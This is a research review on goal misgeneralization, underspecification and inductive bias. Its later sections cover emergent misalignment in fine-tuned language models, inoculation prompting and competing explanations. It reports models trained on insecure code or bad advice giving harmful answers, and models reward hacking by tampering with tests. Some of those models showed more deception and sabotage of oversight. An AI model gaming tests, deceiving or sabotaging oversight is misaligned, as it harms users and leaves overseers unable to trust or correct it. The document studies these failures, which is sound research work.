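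The same test also shows that an agent doesn't always have a single goal. PPO trains an *actor* network that chooses the moves and a *critic* network that estimates future reward, and here the two shared some layers. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor therefore did not do what the critic rated highest.

The strongest evidence that ascribing goals is useful comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most of them on two different objects in succession. Each agent then faced every pair of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. If an agent has consistent preferences, a single score for each object should be enough to predict its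 choices:

P(A before B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining quarter, the scores picked the more frequently chosen object 89.7% of the time. Nothing in the training had required the agents to be consistent about such pairs.

Brown and Young could also predict preferences from the training history, with a model that assigns a value to each colour and shape. In its simplest form, all values start at zero, and training on an object raises the values of its two features equally until they add up to a fixed target, say 8. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 4 each. If training then switches to a red diamond, the sum for that object is already 4, so red rises to 6 and diamond to 2, while cross stays at 4. The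 model predicts that the agent will choose a black cross over a black diamond, although its latest goal was a red diamond. In the trained agents, values from the first stage did persist, and a feature shared by both goals limited how much value the new feature gained. A full version of the model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. All the agents used one type of network in one type of maze, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence.

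An observer can also misidentify an agent's goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow line experiment in simpler mazes with more than 1,000 agents. Most of the agents trained on a yellow line again chose the yellow gem over a red line, which suggests the goal "go to yellow things". But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. Their explanation is that the network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. Each agent had learned to detect the line mainly through one of those two channels, and which one was arbitrary. Agents that differed only in their training run's random seed were equally skilled but had different preferences. A human observer would naturally describe the goal in terms of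 "yellow", which was the wrong concept for these agents.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a network from the cheese experiment that had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split, the network went to the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close, and a formula using three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the fork, correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of the mazes. Describing the network as simply pursuing the corner would therefore be misleading.

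Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. Of the 128 channels in one middle layer, 11 tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing their values with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most probable move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the network towards a location the researchers had chosen, though this did not work for every location. This answers part of the sceptic's complaint, because something in the network works like a representation of a target. Moving the actual cheese steered the network more effectively, so the researchers had not found the whole mechanism.

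*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied the same combination of methods to a language model that navigates a grid. The model's internal activations contained a rough map showing its position and the goal's, and its moves mostly agreed with this map. The paper concludes that behavioural tests alone can't establish how an agent represents its goals, and notes that no reliable method for attributing goals exists yet.

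The case for using the word "goal" is weakest when a system takes only one step. Shah and colleagues apply it to image classifiers, including the pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues tested, whose misgeneralized goal would be to detect the hospital. This description predicts nothing more than "the network uses the hospital as a cue" does. In a maze, by contrast, knowing an agent's goal lets us predict long sequences of moves through layouts the agent has never seen.

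Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal need not have separate causes. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the distinction a sensible abstraction of behaviour but studies agents in which the two failures are hard to separate. These agents plan by proposing targets for themselves and estimating whether they can reach them. An agent needs to understand its own abilities to estimate well, and better estimates also stop it from favouring bad targets, so improving the estimates reduces both kinds of failure.

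## What decides behaviour where training gives no feedback?

The random seed alone determined which objects Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents preferred. The reward can't explain the difference, because training never made the agents choose between those objects. On one view of such cases, the performance criterion (the score that training optimizes) only narrows the possible solutions to a set, and the learner's *inductive bias* determines which of them it learns. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

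### The set of near-optimal solutions

Let F be all the solutions a learner could return, and let R(f) be the expected loss of solution f on the training distribution P. The near-optimal set is

F_ε = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest expected loss that any solution in F achieves and ε is a small allowance for imperfect training. The two deadline programs that tied at 0.25 both belong to this set even when ε is 0.

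D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar expected loss. This does harm when those predictors behave differently after a distribution shift.

Suppose f is the best solution, and g gives the same outputs everywhere except on a set of inputs A, where its loss is higher by c on average. Then

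R(g) − R(f) = P(A) · c

so g is near-optimal exactly when P(A) · c is at most ε. However large c is, g stays in the set if A has probability zero in training, and it may stay there if A is merely rare.

The criterion can still constrain behaviour in A indirectly if F is small. A learner restricted to parabolas that fits x² on [0, 1] must also output x² on [1, 2]. Neural networks are much less constrained. Seven yes-or-no features give 128 possible inputs, and a network trained on 64 of them can label the other 64 in 2^64 ways, about 18 billion billion, without lowering its training score. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, checked that a small network can represent almost every such function. They also cite the well-known finding that networks can memorise photographs with random labels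 in not much more time than they take to learn the correct ones. A perfect training score therefore does not determine which function a network has learned.

### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

If the program that scores best on the training data relies on a mark left by a hospital's scanner, the training score conflicts with good behaviour elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and they expect any two well-trained systems to share it. Underspecification can occur without this conflict. One of the programs with near-optimal training scores may work in deployment, but the score doesn't distinguish it from the others, so two runs of the same pipeline may end up with different defects.

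D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model in which β is the rate at which infected people infect others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everybody is susceptible and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from early data. Infections grow at 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the standard formula for the peak gives 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, the starting value of D determined the forecast.

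Nobody can list the near-optimal set for a large network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it by training the same network repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed, which fixes such things as the initial weights. They then compared how much scores varied on an ordinary test and on a stress test, which uses inputs designed to probe one kind of behaviour.

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
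|---|---|---|
| 50 runs of ResNet-50, an image classifier | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 | Heavily pixelated pictures: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 |
| 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger classifier | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 |
| 100 runs of BERT, a language model, on rating the similarity of sentences | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with US employment figures: 0.3 to 0.7 |
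| 100 runs of BERT on working out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | The same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The gender test measured, for example, whether a model judged "a doctor is walking" to be closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and whether such preferences matched the share of women in each job. Among the pronoun models, changing only the random seed produced a slightly wider range than the 0.31 to 0.55 that earlier researchers had found across different types of model. Accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, so the models didn't need the stereotype to do well.

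The medical evidence is weaker. Ten models for detecting a diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). Ten models for skin conditions varied in accuracy on particular skin types, but the variation looked systematic for only one type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

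The seed affects accuracy, as these spreads show, but it doesn't account for most of the drop. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 model's accuracy by 56 points, and the differences between runs were small by comparison. Whatever caused the rest of the drop was common to all 50 runs. Varying the seed also samples only part of the near-optimal set, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, so the spread leaves out solutions that no run reached.

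### One hundred runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained network and used the same examples. They differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

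The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as shared words. Guessing would score 50% on HANS. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. It ranged from 4% to 76% on pairs with an extra phrase in the first sentence, such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" and "The artists saw the manager".

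Most categories of HANS showed much less variation. On passive sentences, where "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", no run got more than 4% right. Nearly every run labelled pairs correctly when word overlap gave the right answer. The runs therefore all strongly favoured the word-overlap shortcut, and chance decided how far each departed from it on certain kinds of sentence.

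*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The models that used sentence structure and those that matched words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of low loss, and moving the weights from one basin to another means passing through regions of higher loss. This may be why an arbitrary difference at the start of fine-tuning can have a lasting effect.

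### Where the bias comes from

Architecture alone sometimes determines which rule a network learns. McCoy and colleagues report an earlier experiment with six types of network, 100 of each, trained on data that fitted two different grammatical rules. In some types, all 100 networks learned the same rule. In others, some networks strongly favoured one rule and other networks favoured the alternative.

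Architecture also affects behaviour through the *parameter–function map*, which maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with it. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single unit might read two bits, x₁ and x₂, and output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. If each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen of them produce one of the two constant functions, which output the same bit for every input. Eleven other functions have one setting each, and the remaining three of the 16 possible functions have none.

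Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the same imbalance in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. With 2^128 possible functions, an even spread would almost certainly have produced no function twice. In fact some functions appeared over and over, and the frequent ones were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten the list of their 128 outputs considerably. This fits a theoretical ceiling on the probability of a function f,

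P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The ceiling falls exponentially as functions get more complex. It doesn't say that every simple function is common.

Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random until something fits, so its bias could differ from that of the map from weights to functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and recorded how each one labelled a test set. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labels. The frequencies agreed closely across several architectures, several variants of gradient descent, and tasks including digit recognition and film reviews. They concluded that the map is the main source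 of bias, and that the optimizer, batch size and learning rate make smaller differences.

Their estimate for random settings is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and their test cases resembled the training cases. The smaller differences could matter more after a shift. In a theoretical analysis of a simple network, D'Amour and colleagues showed that two networks with different random first layers can have the same error on the training distribution but compute very different functions. A small change to the inputs, chosen to hurt one network, tripled its error and barely affected the other.

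Pretraining also affects how a model behaves where later training gives no feedback. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Fine-tuned models that shared a pretrained copy tended to rely on gender to a similar degree. On a test of social stereotypes, the five pretrained copies differed by more than the top six models on the test's public leaderboard did, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. Similarly, the values that Brown and Young's maze agents acquired in their first stage of training persisted into the second.

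McCoy and colleagues changed the order of the examples and the initial weights together, so their design can't show which mattered more. Larger models don't always vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The estimated standard deviation of accuracy on the task's own distribution was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

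### When simplicity helps

Networks favour simple functions, but some other property might explain why they work. Researchers can't test this in most networks because they can't change the strength of the preference. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found that they could change it in networks with the tanh activation function, where a wider spread of initial weights makes the preference weaker.

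They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs of a seven-bit function and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors. A learner that picked at random from all the functions fitting the training data did no better than guessing. When the true function was very complex, every learner did badly, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

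Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This bias was not enough, because the number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity. If the probability of a single function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to find a simple function as a complex one. If the probability falls more slowly, the network is more likely to find a complex one, and most complex functions are wrong on new inputs.

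This is strong evidence that simplicity bias helps on new inputs from the same source, at least for small problems. It doesn't show whether the bias helps after a shift, because the researchers split the inputs at random and the right function was the same for both halves.

### When simplicity hurts

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when a neural network can use either a simple feature or more complex ones. (This is not the Shah who led the goal misgeneralization experiments.) They built artificial data so that they knew how simple each feature was, measured by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. One coordinate needed a single straight cut, while others needed several because the classes alternated along them in five or seven bands. Each feature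 alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

The trained networks used only the simplest feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since those trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy.

The pattern also held for pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph underneath, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard architectures learned to read the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone got 95.4% right. Reading only the digit is near-optimal for the training distribution, but it would be useless if deployment broke the link between digit and vehicle and the vehicle was what mattered.

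In another experiment the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they had fitted most of the cases where the simple feature was wrong, but in a way that didn't carry over to new data. The bias towards the simple feature therefore led training to a solution about five points worse on the training distribution than the best available one, rather than only deciding between equally good solutions. A search over learning rates and other settings didn't fix this.

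It's less clear how often real data produce such extreme behaviour. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature in natural data, and they propose one for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can harm performance on some groups of examples even in balanced data without an obvious shortcut, if one group looks more complex to the model.

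The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A preference for simple functions helps when the simplest function that fits the training data is also right in deployment, but hurts when it is a shortcut. You can't tell from the training score which is the case.

### Does enough varied data settle the matter?

Many engineers would say that underspecification is mostly a shortage of data, and the formula P(A) · c supports this view. If training includes more of the situations in which candidate solutions differ, P(A) rises, wrong solutions drop out of the near-optimal set, and the bias has less influence on which solution is learned. Consistent with this, Langosco and colleagues' agents ignored the coin much less often once 2% of training levels had it in a random place. McCoy and colleagues suggest training on more kinds of sentence as an alternative to building stronger biases into models.

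D'Amour and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers gives mixed support. BiT, pretrained on about 300 million pictures, was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on pixelated images (55.5% against 19.7%). Pairs of BiT models disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 51% for pairs of ResNet-50 models. But BiT's accuracy still varied with the seed. Its standard deviation was lower than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (0.8 points against 2.4) but higher on images with altered contrast (1.9 against 0.8). BiT is also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

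Training data that is more varied in one respect need not make a model more reliable in another. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained on MNLI, scores on one stress test usually correlated only weakly with scores on a different kind of test. An engineer who added training examples to fix one weakness could not count on fixing the others.

Recent language models train on far more text than BERT did, with mixed results. GPT-5.4 lost very little accuracy on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled competition problems, but it failed more than half of the riddles from which Fascendini and colleagues had removed the trick. Such riddles are presumably rare in any collection of text, however large, so more data does little to raise P(A) for them. These tests don't measure variation between seeds, and pretraining models of this size dozens of times would be very expensive.

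Training data can also fail to determine behaviour inside the training distribution. In *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider an engineer who wants a robot's routes through a maze to have a certain mix of lengths and chooses training routes with exactly that mix. A diffusion model, which generates routes by gradually removing noise, learned to solve a standard maze, but its routes were longer on the whole than those in the data. The loss measured errors in the route but not in its length, and small errors tend to make a route longer.

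For example, suppose a straight route has steps of length 1, and each point is shifted sideways at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Shifts to the left and right cancel on average, but both add distance, so the route becomes about 8% longer. A model with such errors can be close to optimal by the training loss and still be systematically wrong about the one quantity the engineer cared about. Nishi and colleagues found similar drifts in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

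Optimality for the training distribution largely determines behaviour where training data are plentiful and the loss measures what matters. It constrains behaviour much less in rare situations and for quantities that the loss weighs only lightly.

### Predicting behaviour from a known bias

Nishi and colleagues also tried to forecast the drift before training the model. They replaced small pieces of the training routes with similar pieces from other routes, added noise and measured the resulting lengths. This imitates the mistakes that diffusion models are known to make. By their account, it closely predicted which values of a quantity the trained models would produce too often or too rarely, in artificial tasks and in applications such as the maze. The forecast requires a good description of the errors a type of model typically makes, and it applies to routes like those seen in training.

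In their 2023 study, Mingard and colleagues could predict how complex a trained network's function would be by combining the network's bias with the fit to the data. They predicted the distribution over many runs on a seven-bit problem, not which function a particular run would find.

A known bias can also fail to favour any one of the rules that fit the training data. In the earlier two-bit problem, training includes only 00 and 11, and four short rules fit the data but disagree about 01 and 10. In the small unit with 27 settings, exactly one setting produces each of these four rules. Knowing the whole parameter–function map would therefore give no reason to expect one rule over the others, and the answer to 01 would depend on where training started.

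Researchers built HANS to test for the shortcuts they expected models trained on MNLI to pick up, and they were largely right about the average model. But nobody could have told from the MNLI scores which of the 100 runs would get two thirds of the swapped sentences right and which would get none. Such predictions are most reliable when researchers know the training history in detail and the new situations vary only in known ways. This was the case in Brown and Young's mazes, where a model fitted to some agents predicted the preferences of others.

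For most systems, the practical way to learn how a model behaves off-distribution is to test it there. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. They add that a stress test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to every model with the same architecture or training method, so an engineer who retrains with a new seed has to run the tests again.

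## How do language models behave outside the situations they were trained on?

Developers rarely release a language model straight after pretraining. They first fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a much smaller set of examples that covers only a few of the situations users later create. The answers that training rewards don't fully determine how the model behaves in other situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published two datasets with identical answers, and models fine-tuned on one behave differently on some other topics from models fine-tuned on the other.

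### Insecure code and the teaching control

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments by Betley's group and adds new ones. The group had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or stated falsehoods, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley's group called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

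GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's group chose after seeing the results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, among the other models in the original study, the effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model.

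Betley's group also built two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code and give a legitimate reason, such as preparing a class. Models trained on either control showed no broad change on the standard questions.

The teaching control uses the same answers as the other insecure dataset but changes the requests. Fine-tuning lowers the average of −log p(answer | request), and neither dataset contains a question about money or politics, so neither training score constrains how a model answers one. Yet the model trained without the teaching requests changed its behaviour on such questions, while the control model apparently did not. Betley's group suggested that an unannounced flaw is hard to explain without malicious intent, whereas giving a teacher the flawed code they requested is simply helpful.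 Because the requests differ, the control doesn't hold the whole training distribution fixed, but it does rule out the idea that the rewarded outputs alone determine how a model behaves elsewhere.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the control data can also cause misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on this teaching dataset with seven random seeds, then put the test questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this message and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without it. GPT-4o barely showed the effect (0.3%). For GPT-4.1, at least, the teaching request had mostly limited the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data.

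### Which models show the effect?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that code is not essential. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every bad-advice dataset had a larger effect than insecure code, and good advice had no effect.

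They also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. It too became broadly misaligned, although it received only scores, not examples written by someone else.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They fine-tuned the open-weight models on insecure and on secure code with two random seeds, and another model scored their completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points lower the models scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open-weight models showed it with both seeds.

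| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No effect | No effect |

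Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67), and the two that showed the effect consistently both have more than 200 billion parameters. I don't think this is a general threshold, though, because other groups have produced the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using bad advice.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is critical of earlier work on emergent misalignment, but it also reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer had much effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples restore alignment, so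 that finding may depend on similar surface features of the data.

Results on 2026 models vary just as widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models, and their susceptibility scores spanned almost the whole scale. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently less susceptible across the eight. Two of the models also lost more than five points of general capability during fine-tuning, and such a loss can lower alignment scores even if the model's inclinations haven't changed.

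### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example with a program that passes the given tests without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this behavior without a dataset of deliberately bad answers like the one researchers wrote for the insecure-code experiments.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack tasks in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses in production. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misaligned behaviour spread beyond the hacked tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured it with chat questions, scenarios in which the model acts as an agent, and realistic sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat questions,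 but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, which lay outside the safety training's distribution.

Other studies of reward hacking found weaker effects. Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, though they saw more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Their strict definition may explain part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which fine-tuning on reward hacks had weak or no effects on two smaller Qwen3 models.

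A model can learn to hack its tests from a small fraction of its training examples. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a mathematical task in which a model can either solve the problem or hack it by tampering with the test, so they could measure hacking exactly. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained hacks, hacking resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which then spread it beyond the original task.

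### Inoculation prompting

If the request affects what a model learns from an answer, developers can change the request to influence what it learns. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then remove it at test time. Two groups developed this method independently in 2025 and agreed on the name.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried inoculation on a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they inoculated against Spanish by adding "You always speak in Spanish" to each training prompt, the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

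They then used a single instruction, which described the assistant as malicious, on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. It greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention flawed code had no such effect.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising to the model. If the model would show the trait with probability p on a training example, the loss from the trait is −ln p, and the slope of that loss with respect to the trait's log-odds is −(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the slope has size 0.99. If the instruction raises p to 0.9, the loss is 0.1 and the slope has size 0.10. Training then pushes about a tenth as hard towards the trait, so there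 is less pressure to change weights that affect every other prompt.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four other settings. In one, they trained a small model entirely on programs that cheat their tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. In another, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, and the test data reversed this pattern. Inoculation recovered most of the lost accuracy.

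Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases, which fits the surprise explanation. The fifth case doesn't fit, because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training, yet they still inoculated it. The method is also sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

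According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's reward-hacking study, and the company has started using it to train Claude. Changing what a model has read about reward hacking seems to be a poor substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good conduct did not prevent emergent misalignment.

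### What the standard tests miss

Inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training prompts. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset of personal answers that match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. With no system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), most of the inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring the inoculation instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the behavior.

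*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the triggers that bring back more of the behaviour produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This closeness predicts a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone.

How the training answers are produced also affects how often misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, with an inoculation prompt, on deliberately wrong trivia answers. The inoculation prompt later triggered misalignment in 21.6% of responses when another model had written the answers, and in 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered the rate further, to 3.1%. Training on a model's own answers and including written reasoning are both closer to Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may be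 why inoculation worked so well there.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, and training on harmful answers may strengthen the model's tendency to write like a villain. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, ten most strongly controlled misalignment, and one of them, which they call a "toxic persona", was particularly effective. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Some of o3-mini's reasoning after training also referred to a "bad boy persona".

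Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Changing the features changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence that the features cause it. The character explanation also fits the teaching control, because a helpful teacher's assistant would write the same flawed code as a saboteur.

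Another explanation is that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions, so a rule such as "give harmful answers" may be easier to learn than "give harmful answers only about code". Soligo and colleagues argued for this in 2026, and Dubiński and colleagues describe that work as finding two distinct internal representations, with the broad one as the default. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

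Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints complicate this account, because the models learned most of the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. Training can therefore reach a narrow solution, but it may be only temporary, since a model stopped early has usually not learned the whole task and may not match the final training loss.

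Models might also give misaligned answers because of cues that they are in a test or a simulation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) offers some support. Its inoculated model had a misalignment score of 0.21 by default, 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. But those words resemble the prompts used in its training, and the effect did not appear without fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues also found triggers unrelated to testing. Their models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers to questions about the sea. Resemblance to the training data explains both results, whereas a special sensitivity to test cues explains only the first.

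*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment entirely by how closely prompts resemble the training data. The study measured how far 822 user prompts lay from the training data in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, cut the misalignment by about half on average.

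The correlation is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network, although many other layers showed the same trend. They object to the character explanation because prompting a model to act evil shows no such dependence on distance. That is evidence against a complete switch of character, but a model could still play one character near its training data and another far away, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results. Distance predicts where the bad answers appear, and the persona features help explain why they are bad in so many different ways.

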